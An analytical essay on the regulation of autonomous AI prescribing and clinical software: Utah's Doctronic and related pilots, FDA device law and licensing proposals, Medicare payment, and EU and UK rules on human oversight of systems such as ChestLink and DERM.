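On 20 April 2026, 11 of the Utah Medical Licensing Board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the drug's dose, side effects, interactions and effectiveness. It warned that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Smith gave AP the example of a patient on a blood thinner who develops a stomach ulcer between renewals.

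The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. They said they could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory and that it should have acted in a public meeting.

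This reply was a good answer to the charge that patients were in immediate danger. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told AP that Utah should have demanded data on refills before launch, and a phase in which physicians approve every renewal is arguably a safe way to collect it. But the reply did little to answer the board's objection to the later phases, when no clinician would reassess the patient before the renewal. It also relied on benchmarks with no pass marks.

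The Utah Medical Board ratified its letter unanimously in open session on 21 May and voted to meet the AI office, according to its *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Public Citizen (2026), a consumer organisation, argued that renewals often depend too much on individual judgement to count as low-risk. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. When the board and the office met in June, one board member complained that the discussion had begun with how to proceed instead of whether to, according to the June *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, later told Fierce Healthcare that the two bodies had set up a joint working group.

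The criticism also led the office to propose restrictions on some of the riskier drugs. Its May memorandum contained the following.

| Drugs | Proposed restriction |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar heart-rhythm drugs | Remove from the formulary |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, other drugs and planned procedures before each refill, and escalate if any answer is yes; first supply of 30 days; physician visit at about day 90, then two reviews a year; current laboratory results on file |
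| Prednisone and other corticosteroids | No automatic renewal of short tapering courses; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Blood test within 30 days of the first refill; physician visit at day 90 |

For most of these drugs, physicians would see the patient at fixed intervals instead of approving each renewal. This is a sensible compromise for harms that develop slowly, such as kidney damage, and the questions about bleeding cover some of the faster ones. The proposals do not mention ticagrelor, another clot-preventing drug on the October 2025 list.

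It is less clear what the state adopted. The AI office's June presentation lists one drug removed and a "clarification of process on certain drugs", without specifying whether the visits and blood tests became compulsory. AP reported in July that several medicines had been removed, including one for irregular heartbeats, while HealthDay (2026) counted two. Fierce Healthcare's summer count of 191 drugs is most consistent with a single removal. Flecainide was the only drug the formulary listed for arrhythmia, so removing it alone could have satisfied the first proposal. The office also announced changes to the company's liability terms and its rules on health records.

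### The later pilots

The agreement with Legion Health covers a smaller and more uniform group of drugs than Doctronic's. Its software renews psychiatric maintenance drugs such as antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepine sedatives. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) summarises three more pilots that followed in October 2026. August AI renews existing drugs for stable adults, much as Doctronic does, and screens them for suicidality. Nolla Health's app scores acne from photographs taken at five angles and chooses among eight creams and gels. Expect Fitness offers physical therapy to women with problems such as incontinence or pelvic pain. Its software assigns a diagnosis code from a questionnaire and drafts a home exercise plan, which physical therapists review at first.

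Nolla and Expect Fitness leave more decisions to the software than the renewal services do, because patients do not need a prior diagnosis from a clinician. However, errors at these two services are usually easier to reverse.

Three of the agreements have published review stages.

| Pilot | Approved beforehand | All reviewed afterwards | Later sampling | Agreement required to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
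| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95%, and no missed hard stops |

August AI and Expect Fitness also have to meet benchmarks and obtain written approval from the state before they reduce human review.

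Doctronic's more favourable figure of 97% would still fall short of the first threshold in Legion's agreement, as the Utah Department of Commerce describes it. This doesn't show that Doctronic's software is worse, because physicians may find it easier to agree about a short list of antidepressants than about 190 drugs for conditions from asthma to gout, and Legion's reviewers might not count a request for more information as disagreement. But Utah's written requirements are less strict for Doctronic, even though its service has the wider range of risks.

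The state also changed how it approves pilots. Nolla met the licensing board before it got permission, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its prescription reviews, according to HealthDay. In the first phase, two physicians review each prescription, Holland & Knight reports. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the October pilots would have outside evaluators. These changes address one of the main weaknesses of Doctronic's results, which is that the company's own physicians produced them. They will also take a lot of people's time. In June the AI office was already asking the board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

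### What a pass mark proves

A pass mark commits the state to a standard before anyone has seen the results, but small samples make it an imprecise test. Suppose each of Nolla's first 100 patients receives one prescription and physicians agree with 95 of the prescriptions. Nolla has met the mark, but its true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. The chance of passing depends on the true rate as follows.

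| True agreement rate | Chance of at least 95 agreements in 100 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6% |
| 93% | 29% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 97% | 92% |

Software at 93%, which is below the standard, would pass more than a quarter of the time, and software that exactly meets the standard would fail more than a third of the time. If a company could repeat the phase with new patients, the 93% software would have a 64% chance of passing within three attempts. An agreement therefore needs to limit attempts as well as set the pass mark.

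Legion's test is harder to pass by luck. To exceed 98% in 250 requests, the software can have at most four disagreements, and software with a true rate of 97% would stay within that limit only about 13% of the time. The second test allows nine disagreements in 1,000 requests. The same software would average 30 disagreements and almost certainly fail, but physicians would discover this only after the prescriptions had gone out.

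The seemingly absolute rule about hard stops is a weak test if few patients trigger one. If only five of Nolla's first 100 patients had a condition that should stop the software, catching all five would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 45%. It would be better to test the software with invented patients who each have a disqualifying condition, which would be faster than waiting for more real cases and would put no real patient at risk. If the software stopped all of 300 varied test cases, its true miss rate on cases like those would probably be below 1%.

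Serious harm is rarer still and takes far more cases to measure. If no serious event occurs in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, because at that rate a run of 250 clean cases would happen one time in 20:

(1 − 0.012)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05.

At that rate, a service that issued 10,000 renewals a month would seriously harm 120 patients each month. If none of the 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two phases had a serious event, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%, or 24 patients a month. That calculation would still favor the software, because in the first 250 cases a physician could stop a dangerous renewal before it did harm. To judge the software itself, the state would have to count the serious errors that physicians caught as well as the harms to patients.

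These limits also apply only to the software version that physicians tested. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has warned that vendors may change a tool substantially after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again, according to TechTarget. If the vendor changed the underlying model in month eight, the first 250 cases would be much weaker evidence of how the tool performs.

How reviewers count agreement can matter as much as the number of cases. On Doctronic's figures, the agreement rate is 91% if the first physician's verdict decides, which is below a 95% threshold, and 97% if either physician's approval is enough. If both had to approve, the rate would be around 85%. Nolla's first phase also uses two physicians, so the company and the state need to decide whose verdict counts before the first results come in.

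## Does US law treat such a system as a device or as a practitioner?

Utah's pilots might break federal law even if physicians had agreed with every decision the software made, because a state can suspend only its own rules. American law divides the regulation of medicine between the federal government and the states. The FDA, a federal agency, regulates products such as drugs and medical devices, and reviews many devices before companies may sell them. The states license the people who practise medicine and decide which of them may prescribe.

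Prescribing software has features of both a device and a practitioner. A company builds and sells it as a product, but it also makes a decision that the law has reserved for licensed people.

### Two questions of federal law

Sara Gerke of the University of Illinois, Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School and Ravi Parikh of Emory University argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that Utah's waiver does not by itself make Doctronic's service lawful. Gerke separates two issues in *Autonomous AI-based drug prescribing rife with potential problems*, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. One is whether the software is a medical device, which would typically need FDA authorisation before launch, even for a pilot. The other is whether federal law allows software to prescribe at all.

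Federal law defines a device mainly by its intended purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. In *Outrage of the Month* (2026), Steinbrook quotes the three scholars' view that the chatbot "should probably be considered a device". In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), the physician Eric Bressman reaches the same conclusion from FDA guidance.

A company cannot easily escape the definition of a device with a disclaimer. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) explains that the FDA may look beyond marketing to a product's design and to what the company knows about how customers use it. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) quotes a description of Doctronic's system, which says that it "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow". That description may encourage a state to treat the system like a practitioner, but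 it also clearly states a medical purpose.

Federal law requires a "practitioner licensed by law" to authorise a refill, and Gerke takes this to mean a human. If that is right, drugs dispensed on the software's authority alone may count as misbranded. The University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal* notes that misbranding can carry civil or criminal penalties.

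According to Bressman, Utah and Doctronic argue that authority to prescribe falls under the law of medical practice, which is a state matter. This is a serious argument about who may prescribe, because the words "licensed by law" point to state licensing, and states have let nurse practitioners prescribe without asking the FDA. If Utah's legislature licensed software, a court might accept it as a practitioner.

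Utah has promised not to enforce certain rules against unlicensed practice, but it hasn't licensed Doctronic's software. Doctronic could reply that each renewal names a licensed clinician as the prescriber. That argument is good while a physician approves every renewal, but much weaker once the clinician contributes only a name, since Gerke thinks a human probably has to take part in the decision.

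The states' argument is weaker support for the claim that the software is not a device. State licensing of surgeons does not exempt surgical robots from federal review. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) attributes the FDA's inaction largely to its lack of authority over medical practice. Yet the FDA could, without telling any doctor what to prescribe, require evidence that renewal software works.

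The dispute may stay unresolved for a long time, because patients and doctors cannot sue to enforce the federal statute. Doctronic's executives would not tell AP whether they had sought the FDA's permission. An FDA spokesperson said in July 2026 that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, but announced no action against those already in use.

### The exemption for advice to clinicians

Much clinical software lawfully avoids device regulation because it only advises a professional. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and the FDA explains how it interprets the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued in early January and replaced later that month. The guidance is not binding, but it sets out how the agency intends to apply four conditions:

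- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from an electrocardiogram.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

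The guidance allows software to give a wide range of advice. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that offers a doctor a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, software may suggest a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and recent hospital stays. It may also predict someone's future risk of a heart attack, but predicting the risk over the next 24 hours remains a device function. A doctor facing an emergency is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning, and the FDA notes that urgency makes automation bias worse.

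Nolla's acne app would fail the image condition even if a dermatologist approved every prescription, because it scores photographs of the patient's skin. Doctronic's first phase is harder to classify. A physician receives a recommendation and can check it, which resembles exempt advice. But the chatbot also deals directly with patients, and the FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device. Once no clinician has to approve a renewal, no professional receives the advice, and the exemption no longer fits. Removing clinician approval could therefore make the software a device even if its code stays the same.

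The exemption requires that a clinician be able to review the advice, so the FDA recommends explaining in plain language how the developer built and tested the software and which patient data are missing. The exemption doesn't require proof that clinicians actually review the advice. Even the specially trained physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse when some of the AI's advice was wrong. A developer whose records show that doctors approve most recommendations within two seconds has good reason to know that they rely on the software. Since the FDA may consider what a developer knows about the software's actual use, such records could weaken the developer's claim to the exemption.

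### A grid for generative AI

Generative AI produces new text or other content and can answer almost any question, so testing every possible use is impossible. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The FDA left open whether it has the legal authority to do everything the paper describes.

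The FDA proposes to judge each function by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four levels of independence. Software may give information, such as a risk score, direct someone to act, such as by urging them to seek emergency care, take an action itself under a clinician's supervision, or act fully autonomously.

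The second axis strongly affects the ranking. Autonomously prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep would rank below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice on adjusting insulin would rank high even though the software only provides information. The FDA also suggests ranking some functions higher when patients use them directly, because patients often cannot tell that an answer is wrong. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice less directive.

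On this grid, one service can include functions with very different risks. Doctronic's chatbot renews both vitamin E and the blood thinner apixaban, and the grid would place those renewals far apart. That partly answers the AMA's complaint, reported by AP, that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". But a company could place its product on the grid and still not know what to submit. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, how the grid corresponds to the existing device classes, or which functions count as devices at all.

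### Exams, then practice

The FDA would test these devices somewhat as medicine tests doctors. The equivalent of an exam is benchmarking, in which the software answers large sets of test cases without affecting any patient. Innolitics lists ten things a benchmark might cover, including whether the software escalates emergencies, stays within its permitted task when someone tries to manipulate it, admits uncertainty and calculates doses correctly for patients with poor kidney function. Sending everyone to an emergency department would also count as a failure. A company would have to test the finished product, because good scores for its foundation model would not show how the product behaves.

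Clinical confirmation would follow. The company could run the software on past patients' data, run it silently alongside real care, have actors play patients, have clinicians judge its handling of real cases, or conduct a prospective study, such as a randomised trial. A prospective study is the most demanding of these methods, and the FDA would not require one for every product. Where no single answer is correct, the software might be compared with a panel's consensus or with "a median clinician in practice". The median clinician is close to the care most patients get, but not to what is available to someone who would otherwise see nobody.

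The FDA would want the people who judge the answers to be independent of both the company and the foundation model's developer. Utah's first results would not meet that standard because Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals. Innolitics reads the paper as also allowing an AI judge that is equally independent, but such a judge can still have the same weaknesses as the product.

### Less evidence before release?

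The paper's most consequential idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The company would periodically rerun the benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for declining performance. It could also agree with the FDA in advance on a plan for certain updates, which would then need no new application.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Lenz (2026) is more doubtful, writing in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers, and that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but been reluctant to make them.

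Accepting less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards makes most sense for problems that a benchmark can detect. A company could rerun its tests every night and discover a faulty update before it affected many patients. But clinicians who check only a tenth of decisions can miss rare errors for months, and patients would be exposed to those errors in the meantime. If the FDA lacked the power to enforce the monitoring, the company would have gained early access to the market in return for little more than a promise to monitor.

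Monitoring is harder still when another company controls the foundation model. A renewal service might pass its benchmarks and behave differently the next day because its supplier has changed the model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA asked how device companies should detect such changes. The agency also proposed that model developers voluntarily file confidential descriptions of their training data, known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates. A device company could refer to the file with the developer's permission, but would still have to prove that its own product works. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have limited incentive to disclose this information. A contract that lets the device company keep using the tested version would protect patients more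 directly.

The FDA asks whether agentic systems, which carry out several steps or use other software, need extra safeguards, but it proposes no separate framework for them. One suggested benchmark tests whether such a system stops for a human before an irreversible action. How much autonomy that leaves depends on what counts as irreversible. For example, a pharmacist can cancel a prescription before the patient collects it, but can't reverse a dose the patient has swallowed.

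Formal rules may take years. Covington recalls that the FDA published a discussion paper on other medical AI in 2019, and key guidance followed only years later. In the meantime, individual decisions can set precedents. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* describes one from December 2025, when the FDA cleared UpDoc's software for managing type 2 diabetes medication. Patients speak or type to a language model, which collects their data, and the software gives them new instructions under a treatment plan a clinician has already specified.

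Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. That probably explains why the FDA could say seven months later that it had authorised no AI chatbots. The design also largely avoids the dispute about who may prescribe, because a clinician has authorised the plan in advance. It is less useful to Doctronic's customers, who come to that service because their clinician's authorisation has run out.

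### Licensing the software

Bressman thinks device regulation suits software with one narrow task, such as reading a CT scan, but that generative AI needs something closer to a medical licence. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) set out the idea in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, software would have to pass national exams and then work under supervision in accredited health systems, like a doctor in residency. Its licence would specify which tasks it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. A board could order corrections or suspend the licence.

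Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel disagree about how much physicians add to good software, but in April 2026 they joined Alon Bergman in proposing a similar licensing system. They want Congress to create a federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, whose certification would bind the states. Bergman's example of where such software could be used, reported by Penn LDI, is a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The software would have to match the median human score on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and then treat a set number of patients under review. Its first licence, valid for a year or two, might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician. Even these supporters of licensing might therefore not allow what Doctronic is permitted to do in the later phases of its Utah contract.

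Bressman doubts that a board-style exam is still a meaningful test, since generative models can excel at exam questions and still invent facts or agree too readily with a patient. The objection is persuasive, because an exam designed for people does not test abilities that every human candidate has and software may lack. A licence for software would also have to apply to a particular version, because an update, unlike a doctor's further training, could replace most of what the examiners tested. If a board suspends one doctor, colleagues can often see that doctor's patients, but suspending a widely used system could leave two million patients without their usual service on the same day.

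Some states may act before Congress does. AP reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many of them based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI. The institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) compares this approach to how nurse practitioners gained authority through supervised practice. The bill would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what the AI may do, to stop doctors from protecting their own business. This would also make safety restrictions harder to adopt. If the threshold were two-thirds, five members of a 14-member board could block a restriction that the other nine wanted. A state licence would not settle whether the software is a device under federal law.

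### Recognising or forbidding an AI prescriber

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) would change the federal definition of a prescriber to include qualifying AI. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* explains that state law would have to authorise the technology to prescribe the drug too. The bill also requires FDA approval, clearance or authorisation, so it would treat the software as both a device and a practitioner, and Utah's waiver alone would not qualify the software. The bill had not left committee by April 2026, according to Bressman. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

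Other lawmakers have taken the opposite approach. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids AI to conduct therapy or make therapeutic decisions independently, though licensed therapists may use it for administrative work. New York Senate bill S7263, introduced in 2025, would make a chatbot's owner liable for advice that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it, even if the chatbot disclosed that it was not human.

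A ban is easiest to defend for psychotherapy, where the conversation is the treatment and a patient may disclose suicidal thoughts. It is harder to defend when it stops someone from getting a routine prescription renewal and no clinician is available. New York's approach could also discourage companies from giving sound medical information, because general information is often hard to distinguish from advice about one person's illness. But lighter rules leave patients to judge advice that, as the FDA recognises, they often cannot check.

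### What Medicare pays for

Even when the law permits software, a hospital may decide not to use it if it costs more than it brings in. In July 2026 the agency that runs Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, proposed a payment category called "Software as a Medical Service". The category appeared in two proposed rules for 2027, one for hospital outpatient care and one for physicians' fees, according to Wilson Sonsini's *CMS Proposes Payment Frameworks for "Software as a Medical Service"* (2026). Becker's *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* defines the category as software that analyses patient data to produce a diagnosis, risk score or treatment recommendation.

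The Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) reports that the hospital proposal would move 21 billing codes to a new payment track, including codes for software that detects diabetic retinopathy. Medicare would temporarily place the software in payment groups for new technology and pay for it separately, according to Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*. McDermott+'s *CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) proposed rule takeaways* explains that the physician proposal would cover laboratory services that consist only of an algorithm.

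Separate payment can change whether a hospital uses a program. Suppose the program costs $40 per use. If Medicare pays one fixed sum for the whole visit, the hospital loses money on each use unless the program saves at least $40 in staff time. If Medicare pays a separate $50, the hospital gains $10 per use, whether or not the patient benefits. Separate payment could spread eye screening to clinics that cannot afford it now, but it would also reward running software on patients who don't need it.

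The category includes both retinal screening, which can work without a clinician, and software whose results a clinician interprets. If the fee is the same for both, a hospital saves money by choosing the version that needs less of a clinician's time. Authorising a prescription fits the category less obviously, and Doctronic's patients pay the $4 themselves.

The FDA's TEMPO pilot, announced in December 2025, links payment to regulation more directly. Selected companies can supply digital devices for chronic conditions to a Medicare programme that pays for improvements in patients' health. The FDA may hold off enforcing some requirements, including authorisation before sale, while the companies collect data on how the devices perform. Unlike a fee for each renewal, payment for lower blood pressure gives a company a reason to find out whether its software works. But it also gives the company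 a reason to prefer patients whose blood pressure is easy to lower.

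## What do the EU, the UK and countries short of clinicians require?

In the European Union, prescribing software is a device. It cannot be the prescriber, because EU medicines law defines a prescription as one issued by a qualified professional. The American dispute about whether such software is a device or a practitioner therefore hardly arises. A company that wanted to copy Doctronic's service in the EU would need a change in the law as well as a device certificate. Software that reads images or sorts patients can do more on its own, within limits set by the Medical Device Regulation, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

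### Which clinical systems count as high-risk?

The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in the patient's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The rule doesn't mention autonomy, so an advisory program and an autonomous one that grade the same scan can end up in the same class.

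Before a device in class IIa or above can be sold, it must be examined by a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to assess devices. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that most AI devices that need a notified body are also high-risk under the AI Act, passed in 2024, and that their device class stays the same. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists two main exceptions: most class I devices, and devices that a hospital makes for its own use, unless a notified body has assessed them. A hospital that wrote its own software for clearing X-rays could therefore avoid the high-risk rules, although its patients would face the same danger as if it had bought a product. Device law limits this option somewhat, because a hospital may build its own device only if nothing equivalent on the market meets its patients' needs.

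The Act also lists some uses as high-risk in their own right, including sorting emergency patients, ranking emergency calls and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare. Some triage software falls under both this list and the medical device route, and Bird & Bird's *Navigating the interplay of MDR and AIA* says the device route then prevails.

### Must somebody check each case?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The degree of oversight depends on the risk, the setting and how autonomous the system is.

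Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve each case. The legislators explicitly required people to confirm individual results elsewhere in the article. When police use AI to identify someone remotely by their face, two people must normally verify the match before anyone acts on it.

A stricter reading relies on the requirement that an overseer be able to decide, "in any particular situation", to disregard or reverse the output, which is impossible if nobody sees it. The permissive reading seems to fit the text better, since being able to intervene does not require checking every output. But a hospital that filed every "normal" report unseen, without sampling, alarms or anyone assigned to watch the system, would struggle to argue that its oversight was effective. The Act also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

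No court has settled the point, and none is likely to soon, because the duty does not yet apply. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed the EU's high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready.

| Date | What begins to apply | Clinical example |
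|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 (unchanged) | Disclosure that a person is dealing with AI | A symptom-checking chatbot |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone systems | Software that ranks emergency calls |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | A device that reads chest X-rays |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for systems intended for public authorities | Software that decides eligibility for public healthcare |

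Some products may stay outside Article 14 for much longer. According to Cooley, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. This gives developers a reason to delay major improvements, and a hospital buying X-ray software in 2029 could get a product that never had to meet the oversight rules.

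The rules may also change, because amendments allow the EU to limit AI Act duties that overlap with device law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. Classification is also unsettled. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the trade association MedTech Europe said in a recent consultation that it was unclear how the high-risk rules treat devices that combine AI with fixed rules. This design is common in autonomous products because developers use fixed rules to build hard stops.

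### Decisions made solely by a machine

Data-protection law is already in force and is in some ways stricter. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European regulators' guidance counts decisions that affect access to health services as significant.

The article has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision uses health data, the patient must have explicitly consented or a law must permit the processing for reasons of substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in either case. Hospitals usually process health data on the ground that care requires it, which meets neither condition. A hospital could therefore use a certified device,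 oversee it as Article 14 requires and still break data-protection law if it never obtained explicit consent and no specific law covered the service.

The hospital's best defence is that the software only reports a normal X-ray, and the patient's doctor decides what to do. The EU's Court of Justice weakened this kind of argument in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender who receives the score "draws strongly" on it. A family doctor who receives a normal report will usually rely on it heavily, though one who also examines the patient has more information than a lender who sees only a score. The same reasoning could apply to autonomy by default, where a clinician approves outputs without reading them.

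A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### A certificate to report normal X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, obtained a European certificate in 2022 to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It issues a final report only when it finds no abnormality with high confidence, and leaves every other image to a radiologist. Oxipit aimed it at primary care, where most X-rays are normal.

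ChestLink is a class IIb device, so a notified body had to assess Oxipit's quality system and its technical and clinical evidence. The company must also keep monitoring the product and update its safety report at least once a year. Oxipit planned to introduce the software at each hospital in three stages. Oxipit would first analyse the hospital's past X-rays to see how many the software could clear. Radiologists would then check the software's reports before it was allowed to report alone. This resembles Utah's staged review, except that Oxipit's first stage puts no patient at risk.

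The certificate permits sale throughout the EU but does not give every hospital permission to use the software unsupervised. European radiation-protection law makes a health professional responsible for each medical exposure, including evaluating the result. A national authority could decide that a radiologist meets this duty by auditing the software, or it could require a person to read each image. The same certified product might therefore be allowed to work unsupervised in one country but only as an assistant in another.

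### Skin lesions in the National Health Service

The United Kingdom has gone further with skin cancer. DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, assesses moles and other lesions in patients whom a family doctor has urgently referred for suspected cancer. A staff member photographs the lesion through a magnifying lens, and the software classifies it. If DERM classifies the lesion as benign, a hospital that uses it autonomously can discharge the patient without a dermatologist seeing the images. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London has used it this way. Early sites had a dermatologist check the lesions DERM classified as benign, and some later dropped that check.

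DERM obtained a European class III certificate in 2025. The higher class makes sense, because a patient with a missed melanoma may go home reassured and die of it. That risk would also make it hard for DERM to meet Muyskens and colleagues' low-risk criterion. The case for DERM depends more on its accuracy and on the long queue for dermatologists, in which patients with melanoma wait behind many who have harmless moles.

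In May 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments and technologies to use, recommended DERM for three years while hospitals gather more evidence. The software must keep its regulatory approvals, and the company must report the results to NICE at the end of that period. NICE wanted to know how DERM compares with dermatologists who review photographs remotely, how many referrals it avoids and how well it works on black and brown skin, which earlier studies had seldom included.

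The last question will be the hardest to answer. Suppose a hospital assesses 10,000 patients, of whom 300 have black skin, and three of those 300 have skin cancer. If DERM catches all three, its true miss rate in that group could still be as high as 63%. Hospitals would have to pool their results for years to get a useful estimate, and until then a dermatologist's check would be most valuable for the patients about whom least is known.

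British data-protection law has also moved away from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restrictions on automated decisions but broadly kept them for health data. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so a decision should still count as solely automated if a dermatologist clicks through the results without reading them.

### Learner plates for software

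British device regulation was not designed for products like DERM. Many developers classify their own software as class I, which lets them register it without an outside assessment, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. In the regulator's call for evidence, 73% of respondents disagreed that current rules ensure adequate safety and performance. Such calls tend to attract people with strong views, but the independent commission that studied the evidence also concluded that some self-registered software needs closer oversight.

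The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has been testing possible rules since 2024 in a programme called AI Airlock, where companies, regulators and health service staff work through the problems that a particular product raises. Joining the programme does not mean that a product is approved. According to the MHRA, the pilot showed that developers need to ground a model's answers in verified clinical information, and that someone has to watch for users who rely too much on the software. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* describes seven further case studies, carried out between April 2025 and May 2026. The second phase covered language models, cancer diagnostics and what to do when a product's permitted uses expand. A third phase, which opened for applications in October 2026, concentrates on monitoring products after release.

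Airlock's budget is £1.2 million a year, which limits how many products it can examine. A newer scheme in London is closer to Utah's approach. Up to ten manufacturers will use their devices on real patients under the regulator's oversight, according to the MHRA's *Pioneering AI health innovations regulatory sandbox launched*.

The independent commission, which the MHRA set up in September 2025, gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. Its report, summarised in the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), proposes staged authorisation, which it compares to a learner driver's "L-plates". A new model would start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation if it performed safely in real care. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, a way for the public to look up safety incidents involving a device, and stronger enforcement powers,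 including fines.

A discussion paper put to the commissioners proposed regulating agentic systems in tiers, based on how much a system does alone. The commissioners liked the tiers but wanted to consider other factors too, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* (2026). Considering the harm an error could do, for instance, would avoid a weakness of the AMA's billing scale. The commissioners also thought that AI agents, like junior doctors, should prove themselves on simpler work before taking on riskier tasks. The analogy is limited, because practice on simple cases usually teaches a doctor something about hard ones but may not make software any better at them.

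The public's conditions for using AI may be hard to reconcile with autonomy. In workshops with 78 people in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, participants made accuracy their top priority and human oversight a critical condition. Henrietta Hughes, the commission's deputy chair, said patients want to know that AI "supports rather than replaces clinicians". DERM replaces the dermatologist for the patients it discharges. A hospital could answer that dermatologists still oversee the service by auditing it, but the participants may have had closer oversight in mind.

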